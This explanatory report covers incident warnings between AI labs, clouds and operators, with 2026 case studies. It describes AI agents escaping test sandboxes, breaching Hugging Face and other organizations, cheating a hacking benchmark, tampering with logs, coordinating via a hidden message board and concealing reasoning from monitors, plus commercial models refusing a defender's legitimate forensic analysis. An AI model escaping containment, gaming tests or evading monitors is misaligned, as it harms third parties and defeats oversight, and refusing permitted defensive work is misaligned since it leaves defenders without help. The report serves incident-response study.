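# How warnings about AI misbehavior travel between labs, clouds and infrastructure operators

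## Who can notice a dangerous AI system, and who can stop it

Companies increasingly connect AI models to tools such as web browsers, email and business software so that a model can carry out a task over many steps with little supervision. Engineers call a model set up this way an agent. An agent can delete files, move money or log in to other computers. When it does so against its owner's wishes, the organization that knows is often not the one that can stop it, so someone has to warn the one that can. A warning is a message that an AI system is compromised or acting dangerously, sent to an organization so that it can respond.

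Computer security teams have exchanged warnings like these since the late 1980s. The arrangements for AI are much newer, and most evidence of how well they work comes from a few recent cases, including the July 2026 intrusion that involved OpenAI's models and the model-sharing platform Hugging Face.

### The parties and their switches

A town's water utility might use an AI assistant to read maintenance tickets and book pump repairs. A software company built the assistant and sold it to the utility, using a model made by a lab, meaning a company that trains and runs advanced AI models. The assistant runs on machines belonging to a cloud host, a company whose computers or platform run a model, an agent or the software around it. The utility is an infrastructure operator because it runs an essential service, as power companies, banks and railways do. Outside evaluators and government bodies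 are less directly involved. Evaluators test models for dangerous abilities and weaknesses, some under contract to a lab and some on their own initiative. Government bodies collect reports, share intelligence and regulate.

| Party | What it can usually see | What it can switch off |
|---|---|---|
| Lab | Requests to its model and the model's answers, across many customers | A customer's access, an agent's abilities, a whole model version |
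| Cloud host | Accounts, machines and network traffic | The machines and accounts it rents out |
| Company that builds the model into a product | Its users, its instructions to the model, the tools the agent calls | The product, or one tool inside it |
| Infrastructure operator | Effects in its own systems, such as odd logins or changed settings | Its own accounts and connections |
| Outside evaluator | How a model behaves in tests | Its own tests |
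| Government body | What others report, plus its own intelligence | Usually nothing directly; it asks or orders a company to act |

One company can hold two of these roles, as when a lab sells its own agent straight to the utility.

Labs have the most ways to stop a dangerous AI system. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) drew on more than 20 industry leaders, officials and other experts to rank what AI security needs most. (Three of its authors work at Irregular, a company that sells security testing to labs, and the paper discloses that its recommendations could enlarge that market.) It describes AI providers revoking access, isolating the endpoints at which a model answers requests, freezing further training, rolling back to an earlier version and restricting what agents may do. A company that deploys the model can disable the affected application or cut off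 a compromised connection. For organizations under attack, the paper mentions only guidance on how to detect the attack, work out who is behind it and deal with police or regulators. The water utility is in roughly this position. It can disconnect its own systems, but that stops the agent only there.

The duty to detect a dangerous AI system and the power to stop it are not very well matched. The Coalition for Secure AI's *AI Incident Response Framework, V1.0* (2025), an industry document, divides responsibilities between "providers" (model developers, agent developers and hosts) and "consumers" (application developers and the organizations that use the result). Providers are responsible for the soundness of the model and the security of the machines, and consumers for detecting incidents. Under this division, the software company and the utility watch for incidents, while the lab can shut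 the model off everywhere.

### Scattered signals

Labs do a good deal of monitoring, which *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes as layered. Automatic filters check requests and answers as they pass, and slower classifiers recheck whatever the filters flag. Other monitors periodically search accumulated logs for patterns that the fast filters miss. These periodic reviews are useful for learning, but by the time one finds something, an agent may have finished what it was doing.

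People still catch many problems that automatic monitors miss. Yan and colleagues (2025), cited by Sidhu and colleagues, found that humans rather than automatic monitors reported 38.3% of the production incidents they analyzed in generative AI cloud services. Production incidents include ordinary service failures, so the figure is indirect evidence about dangerous behavior. Monitors would probably be better at detecting an outage, which has obvious signs, than an agent using a valid password for the wrong purpose.

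The signs of a single event can be spread across several companies. Sidhu and colleagues name partner companies, cloud hosts, downstream developers and the applications that use a model's output, and conclude that no single party can see all the indicators of harm. In the water utility's case, the lab might see a burst of strange requests from one customer among a great many. The cloud host might see a machine opening connections to unfamiliar addresses, and the utility might see a login at three in the morning. Each of these could have an innocent explanation. Together they would be alarming, but nobody sees all three. Sidhu and colleagues list how the parties should share the job of monitoring as an unsolved problem.

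Outside evaluators may know exactly what is wrong with a model without knowing everyone who needs to hear about it. Bommasani, Singer and colleagues (2025) point out in *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* that a weakness in one lab's model can affect every product built on it, and that other developers' models often share the weakness. They call for mechanisms to route an evaluator's findings to all the parties who may have to act. They also note that some labs' terms of service forbid safety research, so a tester who speaks up risks a ban or a lawsuit. In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter asking for legal protection.

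Part of the system for routing warnings now exists. In Carnegie Mellon University's July 2026 announcement, *CMU Researchers Help Close a Critical Security Gap Across AI Platforms*, Lauren McIlvenny of the university's Software Engineering Institute explains that people who find an AI flaw often report it to a single vendor without checking whether others have the same weakness. The institute helped build FLARE-AI, a website that turns anyone's account of a flaw or incident into a standard, machine-readable report and sends it to the developers, agencies or databases the user picks. This ought to help with weaknesses that somebody could exploit a month from now, but it is much less clear that a web form is suitable when an agent is already inside a pump controller.

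### Hijacked systems and misbehaving ones

A system is compromised when an intruder controls it. For example, a utility's AI assistant might read a maintenance ticket containing an intruder's instructions and start sending the intruder the utility's access codes. Security specialists call this indirect prompt injection. A system can also misbehave without an intruder. An assistant told to shorten the backlog of tickets might turn off the alarms that generate them.

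California's law on advanced AI, SB 53, defines a "critical safety incident" in separate clauses, according to Sidhu and colleagues. One covers unauthorized access to a model's weights (the numbers that make up a trained model), or their alteration or theft, if death or injury results. Another covers loss of control of a model with the same result. A further clause requires no injury and covers a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that shows a materially higher risk of catastrophe. The hijacked assistant doesn't fit neatly into this definition. The stranger never accessed or altered the weights, so the clause on weights would seem not to apply, even if somebody got hurt.

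Who needs a warning also depends on the kind of trouble. Misbehavior is a reason to tell every customer who runs the same model, since their copies may do the same thing. A hijacking may affect only one customer, and closing the intruder's way in may end it. Stolen weights are the worst case for the lab, because it can't shut down a model that a thief runs on other machines. The warning then needs to go to the cloud host renting out those machines. The first signal often doesn't show which kind of trouble it is. In the utility's logs, an assistant under a stranger's control and an assistant acting on its own both look like a valid account doing something odd.

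### Warnings and incident reports

An incident report is an account of an event sent to an authority, usually after the event and for oversight or learning. For example, SB 53 gives a lab 15 days to report a critical safety incident to the California Office of Emergency Services. If a lab's night engineer phones a utility to say that an agent is trying passwords on its pump controllers and that it should disable a certain account, that is a warning. SB 53 shortens the reporting limit to 24 hours when there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury, which brings the report closer to a warning, but it still goes to an authority and not necessarily to whoever is in danger.

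Reports to governments and urgent warnings need different contents. Bommasani and colleagues want reports so that governments can learn of harms nobody predicted, spot patterns across many events and see where existing rules fall short. Completeness matters for these purposes. The European Commission's reporting template, as Sidhu and colleagues describe it, has fields for when an incident started, ended and was detected, for software versions and for the likely cause. An engineer phoning in a warning may know none of this and should call anyway. Gekker and colleagues argue that information-sharing systems should put speed and usefulness ahead of completeness, and should carry indicators and advice that recipients can use during an incident.

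An agency that collects reports may notice a danger common to several companies and alert the rest. But a company can meet every reporting deadline without warning an affected utility.

### Six steps from signal to action

A warning that works passes through six steps, and it can stall at any of them.

1. **Somebody notices a signal.** It may be an automatic alert, a puzzled employee or a customer's complaint.
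2. **Somebody recognizes it as serious.** Monitors produce many false alarms, and staff have to sort them. Sidhu and colleagues found no standard way of classifying AI incidents across companies, so what one company treats as an emergency may sit in another's queue.
3. **Somebody traces it to its source.** This means finding which model, whose account and whose machines are involved. A model rarely gives exactly the same output twice, as the Coalition for Secure AI notes, so investigators cannot simply rerun the episode and depend on saved logs. Those logs may belong to another company.
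4. **The warning goes to the right party.** The sender needs a name and a number, and has to decide between the party that can stop the agent and the party it is about to harm. Often the answer is both.
5. **The recipient believes it.** A call from a stranger urging a water utility to shut down its software could itself be an attack. Checking takes time, and a sender who has never dealt with the utility before has little to offer as proof.
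6. **The recipient acts.** Somebody must have both the switch and the authority to use it at that hour.

Existing plans are strongest on the steps that happen inside one organization. The Coalition for Secure AI sets out five phases: preparation, detection and analysis, containment, eradication and recovery, and a review afterwards. In its sample division of labor, an "incident commander" is accountable for the decision to take a model offline, engineers carry it out, lawyers advise and communications staff are informed. That covers the sixth step, provided the commander's company is the one able to take the model offline. The outline of the phases includes warnings from outside as "vendor alerts", one of several ways a company might learn of a problem. Gekker and colleagues call for frameworks that specify how model developers, platforms and deployers pass incidents to one another and who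 has authority to take disruptive steps. They describe current practice as fragmented and sometimes improvised.

### CERTs, ISACs and the Traffic Light Protocol

Older fields of security have institutions for the fourth and fifth steps. A computer emergency response team, or CERT, receives reports of security problems and coordinates the response. Carnegie Mellon University set up the first one, the CERT Coordination Center, in late 1988, according to TechTarget's *Computer Emergency Response Team (CERT)*. *The CERT Division*, a short history by the Software Engineering Institute, describes how it grew from a small group that handled incidents into a research organization of more than 200 people. Some CERTs serve a single company and can act on its machines, but a coordinating team like Carnegie Mellon's depends on others to act. Its specialists review each reported flaw and, if it warrants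 it, arrange coordinated disclosure, which means telling the makers of the affected products privately so that a fix is ready before the public hears. The university now also has a response team for AI security incidents.

An information sharing and analysis center, or ISAC, is a membership body through which companies in one sector exchange threat information. The National Council of ISACs' *About ISACs* traces the idea to a US presidential directive of May 22, 1998, after which the federal government asked each critical infrastructure sector to set up such a body. The first appeared in 1999. Most are nonprofits, and most can issue threat warnings at any hour. The National Council of ISACs, which coordinates them, has 28 member organizations. It says many ISACs have passed on usable information faster than government partners. That is the centers' own account, but it is reasonable to expect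 some advantage, because a utility that has dealt with its ISAC for years already knows who is sending the warning.

The Traffic Light Protocol is a set of color labels that say how far a recipient may pass on a piece of information. The Forum of Incident Response and Security Teams, an international association, maintains it and published the current version in August 2022. CISA's *Traffic Light Protocol 2.0 User Guide* (2022), from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, gives the meanings:

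- RED is for the individual recipients only. They may tell nobody else, including colleagues who were not in the meeting.
- AMBER may go to people in the recipient's organization and to its clients, if they need to know it to protect themselves. Clients are those who receive cybersecurity services from the organization.
- AMBER+STRICT may go to people in the recipient's organization who need to know, and no further.
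- GREEN may circulate within the recipient's community, which means cybersecurity defenders generally unless the sender defines it otherwise, but not through public channels.
- CLEAR may go to anyone.

Traffic Light Protocol labels have no legal force. They are useful because senders who trust them share earlier and say more, but they can also delay a warning. Under CISA's guidance, the managers of an information sharing and analysis center (ISAC) may forward an AMBER message to their members if the sender addressed it to the ISAC, but they need the sender's permission to forward an AMBER+STRICT message. A utility that receives an AMBER warning about its maintenance assistant may not show it to a neighboring utility unless that neighbor is a client. It must also ask the sender before showing the warning to the software company that supplies the assistant, even though that company is best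 placed to disable the assistant. The sender can avoid this delay by stating at the start of the message who else may see it.

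## OpenAI's models and Hugging Face, May to July 2026

Hugging Face runs a platform where developers publish AI models and datasets. Between July 11 and July 13, 2026, AI agents broke into part of its production systems and took credentials, source code and some internal data. The agents came from OpenAI, which was testing how well some of its models could hack. In the test, called ExploitGym, a model must break into a piece of software and retrieve a hidden answer. OpenAI ran it on a network without direct internet access, but the agents exploited previously unknown flaws in a server on that network, escaped, and searched for the test's answers on Hugging Face.

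The agents were harming Hugging Face, and OpenAI was the company that could stop them. The two companies took nine days from the first break-in to work out that they were dealing with the same agents. The first signs inside OpenAI had appeared much earlier.

Most of the chronology below comes from OpenAI's August 26 technical report, which times many events to the minute, and from Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026). Times are in UTC.

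| Date (2026) | Event | Who knew | Delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| About May 26 | An OpenAI team sees an agent using an improvised message board, and agents reaching the internet without permission | One team at OpenAI | 46 days before the first breach of Hugging Face |
| June 27 | A monitoring tool flags agents scanning the research network; on-call staff advise that the test need not stop | On-call responders at OpenAI | 32 days after the first sighting, 14 days before the breach |
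| July 5 | After an outage, responders find that someone has taken over a server; they shut it down and rebuild it | OpenAI's security leaders | 8 days after the June 27 alert |
| July 7 | OpenAI resumes its hacking tests | OpenAI | 2 days after the shutdown |
| July 8 | Agents reach the internet again | Apparently nobody | Within about a day of the restart |
| July 11 to 13 | Agents break into Hugging Face | Hugging Face, from about July 13 | 6 days from OpenAI's shutdown to the first breach |
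| July 16 | Hugging Face publishes an account and says it has told law enforcement | The public, but not whose agents they were | 5 days after the first breach |
| July 17 | OpenAI contacts Hugging Face as a customer worried about its own data | Each company knows its own half | 1 day after publication |
| July 19 | A separate alert at OpenAI at 12:03; staff begin stopping the test at 17:37 | OpenAI's security staff | 5 hours 34 minutes from alert to first stop |
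| July 20 | Matching credentials link the two investigations | Both companies | 9 days after the first breach, 4 days after Hugging Face published |
| July 21 | OpenAI says publicly that its models did it | The public | 1 day after the match |

### What OpenAI's staff saw before the breach

In late May, the OpenAI team noticed that agents that were supposed to work separately had begun leaving notes for one another on a makeshift message board. The board was on a server running Artifactory, a program that supplied the agents with software packages. OpenAI's accounts do not identify whom the team told, if anyone. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), a blog post published alongside the technical report, acknowledges that the leaders who handled the July 5 alarm were unaware of the message board, which the team had noticed 40 days earlier.

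Also on May 26, agents in another research project found credentials that Hugging Face users had left exposed online and used them to write files to the platform. OpenAI has no evidence that this was connected to the July breach, and it may have discovered the incident only when it later reviewed its records. Still, a thorough look at the forbidden internet access in late May might well have uncovered it, and Hugging Face could then have had a warning six weeks before the break-in.

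The June 27 alert got further, reaching responders who could at least recommend stopping the run. A monitoring tool had detected a port sweep, in which something tries one network connection after another to see which will answer. The responders traced it to an ExploitGym run. According to the technical report, they also saw that the agents were using Artifactory to leave each other messages and to get into the rest of the network. They advised that stopping the run was not required.

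OpenAI doesn't explain that advice. One likely reason is that a hacking test is bound to produce traffic that looks like hacking, so the on-call staff may have taken the sweep as a sign that the test was working. They may also have seen similar incidents before. In a September 9 letter to OpenAI's chief executive, US senator Richard Blumenthal (2026) cites a staff member who told *Time* magazine that "internally, related incidents have been happening for a while". Either way, the on-call staff didn't recognize the signal as serious, and a better detector probably wouldn't have helped.

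The agents continued for another week, until they overloaded the server late on July 4 and it stopped working. In response to the outage, staff opened a security incident at 19:50 on July 5 after finding evidence that somebody had gained administrator control of the server. They took it offline, revoked the agents' credentials, and had a rebuilt server running by 01:16 on July 6. The same day, they reported one of the flaws to JFrog, which makes Artifactory.

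The responders dealt with the compromised server quickly by the standards of a break-in, but the models that had compromised it went back to the same kind of test on July 7. Just after midnight on July 8, about 47 hours after the rebuilt server came up, agents were on the internet again.

The leaders in charge didn't know about the message board or what it meant that agents were working together. On-call staff had seen the board on June 27, and another team had seen it a month earlier. All of them worked for the same company, which makes this a discouraging example for efforts to pass warnings between companies. A leader who had heard all three reports together would have had good reason to ask whether the problem was the models as well as the server.

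OpenAI's technical report of August 26 says some early signals "could have triggered an earlier response", while its blog post of the same day uses "should" instead of "could". Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) agrees with the blog post, saying that the company missed several warning signs and failed to act on them.

### Eleven days without an alert

The next alert in OpenAI's chronology came eleven and a half days after the agents returned to the internet on July 8. The whole break-in at Hugging Face happened during that time. Apparently nobody at OpenAI noticed anything, so there was no warning to pass on.

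OpenAI had monitors that might have caught it. They read a model's chain of thought, the working notes the model writes before it acts. OpenAI ran them on many of its training runs and on most of its internal coding agents, but not on these tests. No monitor was therefore reading the notes of one agent that came across the message board, described what it found as "clearly infrastructure hacking" and wrote that it should not take part.

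OpenAI calculates that its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the breach. That's plausible, but OpenAI has used what it learned from this incident to improve its monitors, and any detector looks better when tested on a case that was used to improve it. A day's notice would have been enough only if the person who got the page had stopped the run, which did not happen on June 27.

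### A warning with nobody to send it to

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with a system that uses a language model to sort security alerts. The system connected signals that looked minor individually. The agents had taken about 17,600 actions, most of which failed. Constellation Research's *Hugging Face OpenAI attack postmortem points to lack of AI agent visibility* quotes the company as saying it had to "correlate thousands of low-signal events across several systems" while the agent kept trying new routes.

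Hugging Face wrote on Thursday, July 16 that it had detected the intrusion "earlier this week". The agents first got data out of its servers early on Saturday, July 11, so detection probably took at least about two days. One of the fixes Hugging Face listed is that a serious signal now pages someone within minutes on any day of the week, which suggests that the weekend contributed to the delay.

By July 16 Hugging Face had removed the intruder, closed the way in and replaced the stolen credentials. It advised users to change their access tokens and check their accounts for recent activity. It knew that an autonomous system had carried out the attack, but could not say who was responsible. It thought the attacker might have used either a commercial model whose restrictions somebody had defeated or a freely downloadable model with no restrictions. Both explanations involved an outsider misusing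 a model, and Hugging Face did not list the possibility that a lab had lost control of its own test.

The third step, tracing the trouble to its source, delayed every step after it. Hugging Face couldn't call the company that was able to stop the agents because it didn't know which company that was, so publishing a post was the sensible alternative. The post contained a decent clue, since Hugging Face said the software around the model looked like a tool for security research. It reached OpenAI within a day.

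Even if Hugging Face had known whom to call on July 13, the breach itself would already have been over. A call would mainly have helped OpenAI, whose agents spent July 13 to 19 working their way into the company's own research network. It might also have helped other services whose accounts the agents had used.

### The models that refused to help

Hugging Face also lost time, though it doesn't say how much, because AI providers' safety filters blocked its requests for help with the investigation. To reconstruct the attack, it had to analyze a log of more than 17,000 events, and it first tried leading models through their makers' commercial online services. The requests included real attack commands and pieces of hostile code, and the filters, according to Hugging Face, cannot distinguish an incident responder from an attacker.

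The July 16 post did not name the providers. A longer account on July 27 identified the models as Anthropic's Opus and Fable, according to *Hugging Face drops in-depth hack report, while OpenAI gives us 7 bullets* (Forlini, 2026). In that account, Hugging Face wrote that the models had "refused a large part of that work". It switched to GLM-5.2, a model from the Chinese company Z.ai that anyone can download, and ran it on its own machines. This also meant that the stolen credentials in the log were not sent to an outside company. The analysis then took hours, where Hugging Face would normally have expected days.

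So the refusals probably did limited damage here. But Hugging Face is about as well placed as any company to find a substitute model and run it at short notice. A water utility in the same position would not have the hardware, and most likely nobody there would know that this was an option.

Hugging Face recommends that defenders choose and vet a model they can run themselves before they need it. It adds that it isn't arguing against safety filters on commercial models. The filters are reasonable because someone planning an attack could paste in the same material and claim to be investigating one. One remedy is for a lab to verify who defenders are beforehand. OpenAI does this through Trusted Access for Cyber, which lets approved security teams use its models for defensive work. OpenAI admitted Hugging Face to the program after the incident.

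### How the two investigations met

On July 17 OpenAI contacted Hugging Face to ask whether the intruder had reached any OpenAI data. *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Simon Willison, 2026) puts this contact on July 16, but OpenAI's own report dates it to the day after Hugging Face published. OpenAI was asking as a possible victim, though it was also the company that could stop the agents that had attacked Hugging Face.

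OpenAI had some reason to wonder whether its own system was responsible. Twelve days earlier, its security staff had dealt with a takeover of one of its servers during a hacking test, and the new report described an autonomous hacking system that resembled a research tool. Hugging Face later said that the name of OpenAI's Artifactory server had turned up in its investigation. If Hugging Face already had that name on July 17, exchanging lists of suspicious addresses and accounts, as security teams routinely do, would have settled the question three days sooner.

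Luck played a large part in uncovering the cause of the Hugging Face intrusion. At 12:03 on Sunday, July 19, OpenAI's monitoring flagged unusual activity by accounts connected with Artifactory. The agents had triggered the alert by attacking OpenAI's own systems, and nobody yet saw a link to Hugging Face. Staff traced the activity to ExploitGym and began stopping the runs at 17:37. During those five and a half hours, agents gained administrator access to one of OpenAI's research clusters and read stored secrets. If the agents had left OpenAI's network alone after July 13, the Hugging Face intrusion might well have stayed unexplained for much longer.

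On July 20, OpenAI's responders found Hugging Face credentials in files from an outside account that the agents had used for storage. They contacted Hugging Face so that it could cancel the credentials. Hugging Face replied that it had already replaced two of them while dealing with an intrusion into its own systems. It had also come across the same outside account and the name of OpenAI's server in its investigation.

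The fifth step, believing the warning, took no time because both companies held the same secret strings of characters, which a hoaxer was unlikely to have. This kind of check may be the most reusable part of the episode, because two organizations can compare credentials, addresses or account names without first agreeing on what happened or who was at fault.

Stopping the agents completely took longer than finding them. By July 20, OpenAI had blocked ExploitGym from launching, and by July 23 its staff reported that they had shut down all work using that family of models. On July 29, ten days after the alert, they found one more version still running with little traffic and shut it down.

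OpenAI (2026) announced on July 21 that its security team had discovered the unusual activity internally, which was true of the July 19 alert. The announcement did not mention the events of late May, June 27 or July 5. OpenAI published its full account of those events 36 days later, on August 26.

### Notices to everyone else

The incident also affected outside organizations other than Hugging Face. In an update on July 28, OpenAI said that its models had used exposed credentials to get into four accounts on four other services during the incident, and a few more accounts during other tests. They had used one of the four accounts to relay traffic and another to store data, and had only read from the remaining two. OpenAI said it would continue to notify the services' owners directly. It didn't name the services, but Modal, a cloud host, confirmed that the models had broken into one of its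 customers' applications.

In September, Nolan (2026) reported in *Fortune* that another group of OpenAI's agents had taken over a German wiki earlier in the year, and that OpenAI confirmed this only after Reuters had published the story. Unnamed employees told Reuters that they had known about it for weeks. Blumenthal's letter cites researchers who found nearly 20,000 posts by agents on the site and suggest that OpenAI knew by June and took steps to cut off the agents' access. If they are right, OpenAI had another early sign that its agents were using other people's systems to talk to one another, at about the time its on-call staff decided to let ExploitGym run.

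Hugging Face heard from OpenAI within about a day of the July 19 alert, while the wiki affair came out through the press. According to SiliconANGLE, OpenAI explained the difference by saying that the two incidents belonged to different categories. The Hugging Face break-in went through the ordinary process for security incidents because it compromised the security of both companies. OpenAI regarded the wiki posts as another case of misalignment, meaning that a model pursues something other than what its developers intended, and it had already written about misalignment in its research. It also said that neither OpenAI nor the industry has a standard for reporting misalignment that appears during training and testing.

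OpenAI's staff could easily have thought about it this way, but it is a poor basis for deciding whom to warn. When agents cover a website with thousands of messages, its operator has the same cleanup to do either way. The June 27 decision may well have had the same cause, if the on-call staff saw a model cheating on a test rather than an intruder.

By late September OpenAI had notified dozens of third parties, according to a company statement relayed in Newsroom America's *OpenAI Says Misaligned Models Breached Third Parties, Notifies Dozens* (2026). OpenAI was sending notices as it identified cases and was working backward month by month from the July incident. It started with cases where models may have bypassed security controls or made an online service unavailable, and cases that had harmed outside websites. A spokesperson quoted in ITPro's *OpenAI and Anthropic admit rogue AI agents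 did more than first thought* said the company was ranking cases by the type and severity of the impact.

Putting the worst cases first is sensible when there is a backlog, but it meant that organizations with older or milder cases were still waiting more than two months after OpenAI knew what its agents could do. On September 25, OpenAI disclosed 53 instances in which agents had posted user-supplied images to image-hosting sites at unlisted links. It had gotten the hosting companies to remove most of the content and was still working on the rest.

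### Whether the government knew

Hugging Face said on July 16 that it had reported the intrusion to law enforcement agencies, but did not name them. Reuters reported that it had told the FBI. Forlini wrote on July 29 that it remained unclear whether and when this had happened, and the FBI declined to comment. In OpenAI's technical report, the chapter on the company's initial response names outside lawyers, the security company CrowdStrike, two research organizations and the affected companies, but no government agency. That doesn't prove that OpenAI told no agency, and whether the law required it to report is a separate question.

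An early report to the FBI would probably not have solved the tracing problem. Until July 20, an agency would have had only Hugging Face's account. To connect that account to events at OpenAI, it would also have needed OpenAI to report the July 5 server takeover, which OpenAI then saw as an internal problem that its staff had already fixed.

It is also unclear when OpenAI's board-level Safety and Security Committee first learned of the breaches. According to the July 21 announcement, staff were regularly briefing the committee. Blumenthal asked for the date it was first told.

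### What the outside reviewers looked at

OpenAI invited METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, and Redwood Research, an AI safety group, to examine the incident. Two people from METR and one from Redwood spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) published their findings in *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* on the same day as OpenAI's technical report. They state that OpenAI removed nothing important to their conclusions, except where they note otherwise.

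The review gives a better idea of how much there was to notice. In a summary of it, Greenblatt (2026) counts about 1,200 agents, each in its own sealed-off environment, using the message board between July 7 and July 13. Within four hours, they had worked out a general way to cheat on ExploitGym. They then spent days on ways to get the cheating past the scoring system, including attempts to tamper with logs, which investigators need to trace an incident.

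The review is less useful for tracing the chain of warnings. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked the reviewers to look only at July 7 to July 13, although the web version of the review by Wijk and colleagues gives the dates in scope as June 26 to July 13. Even the longer period leaves out the sighting in late May and everything from July 16 onward. The review also covered the agents' behavior rather than the staff's, so this report relies on OpenAI's account of who at the company knew what and why the on-call staff let the run continue on June 27. Blumenthal has asked OpenAI why it provided data for such a limited period and whether it refused the reviewers anything they requested.

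### OpenAI's new escalation rules

OpenAI has since extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to all training and testing in which models at least as capable as GPT-5.6 Sol, one of the two models in the incident, can use tools. It has also attached rules about what happens when a monitor finds something:

- The system should notify security and research staff within 30 minutes of concerning activity coming to light. OpenAI describes this as a goal.
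- The most severe alerts page staff at any hour, and the people paged can end the experiment.
- If the paged teams cannot establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity.
- OpenAI is working on a way to end a test automatically when nobody answers the page.

The third rule matters most because it changes what happens when people are unsure. On June 27, somebody had to make a case for stopping the test. Under the new rule, a severe alert stops the test unless somebody can show that nothing is wrong. The June 27 responders could hardly have shown that, because they had just found agents using a server as a way into the network. A pause that day would have come two weeks before the breach.

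The rule would have helped on July 19 as well. With half an hour to notify staff and another half hour to rule out a false alarm, the pause would have come by 13:03, about four and a half hours before responders actually began stopping the runs and before the agents took control of the research cluster. (This assumes that the rule covers alerts from ordinary security tools, which is where the July 19 alert came from. OpenAI describes it mainly in connection with chain-of-thought monitors.)

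Two things could weaken the rules. OpenAI was still working out in August which behaviors count as severe, and people will disagree about events such as a port sweep during a hacking test. The 30-minute limit also helps only if a monitor raises an alert, and the monitors depend on models writing down what they are doing. According to Blumenthal's letter, when OpenAI released its next model, GPT-6 Astra, on September 3, it disclosed that the model was "less monitorable" and showed signs of concealing its reasoning when it was aware of being monitored.

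OpenAI is also writing a protocol that will set out who can make major decisions when a model misbehaves, such as pausing the activity, isolating systems and approving a restart. These include "coordinating affected-party notifications where appropriate", so the protocol should, for the first time, name who is responsible for notifying a company like Hugging Face. OpenAI has published no time limit for these notifications, and both of its 30-minute limits apply to its own staff.

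## Anthropic, Meta and their shared testing company, July to September 2026

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, treated OpenAI's public July 21 announcement about Hugging Face as a warning. Two days later it began searching the records of its own hacking tests and found that Claude models had broken into three real organizations. All three intrusions came from tests set up by Irregular, an Israeli company that checks unreleased models for dangerous hacking skills.

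On July 29 Irregular told OpenAI, another of its customers, that an OpenAI model had hacked a real website while running in the same test environment. Within eight days, OpenAI's post had led, through a competitor and a supplier, to news of another intrusion by OpenAI's own models.

### Anthropic's search

Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that staff started reading transcripts on Thursday, July 23. The same day, they found some in which Claude might have reached the internet, and Anthropic halted all its hacking tests before confirming any break-in. By Friday it had identified all three incidents. It sent notices to Irregular and the affected organizations on Monday, July 27, and published its account on July 30.

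The search covered 141,006 runs (single attempts at a test) in which Claude could have obtained internet access. Six runs involved an intrusion, and four of those affected the same organization. In those four, Claude took credentials and got into a database holding several hundred rows of real data.

Anthropic succeeded partly because it searched for any sign of internet access from a test that should have had none. OpenAI's models had exploited an unknown flaw to get out of a sealed network, but in Irregular's tests the internet connection was open because of what Anthropic calls a misunderstanding with Irregular. A search for OpenAI's flaw would therefore have found nothing. Another lab could run the same search as Anthropic without knowing how OpenAI's servers were built.

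The earliest intrusions dated to April, so at least one victim went about three to four months without a warning. Anthropic concedes that real-time monitoring, or a closer reading of the logs by either company, would have helped. According to Irregular's *Addressing Recent Incidents*, nobody noticed because the logs of a hacking test are full of attacks, ordinary monitoring tools flag most of them, and the real intrusions usually came hundreds of steps into a run. This excuse is only partly convincing. If a test is supposed to have no internet connection, any outside traffic is a reason to stop it, so a monitor doesn't need to tell permitted hacking from forbidden hacking.

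Anthropic took three days, including a weekend, to contact the victims after identifying them. The tests had stopped by then, so Claude was doing no further damage, but anyone else who found the victims' weak passwords and unprotected systems could still have exploited them.

### The organization Anthropic could not reach

Press accounts differ on whether the third victim had been notified. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that Anthropic notified the hacked companies on Monday, while The Record's *Anthropic says its AI hacked real-world companies in three incidents* reported that one of them had still not been contacted at publication. The headline of Chan (2026), *Anthropic discloses that Claude broke out of its cage*, adds that "2 didn't even notice", which could suggest that the third did.

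Anthropic's own wording caused much of the confusion. It writes that it notified all three organizations on July 27, but then that "the two organizations we were able to reach" had not detected anything and that it was "continuing to reach out to the third". Most likely, Anthropic tried all three that day and reached two. CyberScoop's *Anthropic says its AI accidentally hacked three companies during safety tests* gives the same account. Anthropic later writes that the affected organizations had not detected the activity, without excepting the third. It could hardly have known this about an organization it had not spoken to, except in the sense that nobody there had complained.

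Anthropic promised to update the post if details changed. It corrected an unrelated detail on August 3 but had not changed the sentence about the third organization by early September, so it is unknown whether the warning ever arrived. Anthropic does not describe how it tried to make contact, and it mentions no attempt to go through a CERT or the victim's hosting provider, either of which might have had a working contact.

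There may be victims beyond the three Anthropic counts. In one test, Claude published a malicious package on PyPI, the public registry of Python software, and 15 real systems downloaded and ran it in the hour or so before PyPI's security systems removed it. One of those systems belonged to a security company, which is among the three. Anthropic doesn't say who owned the other 14 or whether anyone notified the owners. It did alert the PyPI team and supply the technical details needed to recognize the package.

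### When the other labs learned

Anthropic could warn its own victims and Irregular, but Irregular knew which other labs had used the same test. OpenAI (2026) dates Irregular's notice to July 29, two days after Anthropic's, and says Irregular also told it about related incidents involving other labs. In September, an Irregular spokesperson said that all "relevant labs were notified in late July" (Sabin, 2026, *Google is the latest AI lab with a security testing mishap*).

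| Lab | Break-ins during Irregular's tests | How the lab learned | Notice to the victims | Public disclosure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | Three organizations, the earliest in April | Its own review, July 23 to 24 | July 27; one still unreached on July 30 | July 30 |
| OpenAI | One website | From Irregular, July 29 | Given, but OpenAI published no date or sender | August 4 |
| Meta | One company | Probably from Irregular, late July | Unknown | August 5, after a press report |
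| Google | Three companies, in May | End of July, apparently from Irregular | Google contacted all three; no date published | September 18, after a newspaper asked |

Meta's case became public through the press. Mann reported in The Information's *A Meta AI Model Hacked Another Company During Cybersecurity Testing* that Meta's Muse Spark 1.1 model had breached a company and changed its internal systems. CBS News reported in *Meta says its AI model breached a third-party company during testing* that Meta then confirmed that a model had hacked another organization and blamed a misconfiguration by Irregular. Meta was still investigating, according to a Reuters report in Shepparton News.

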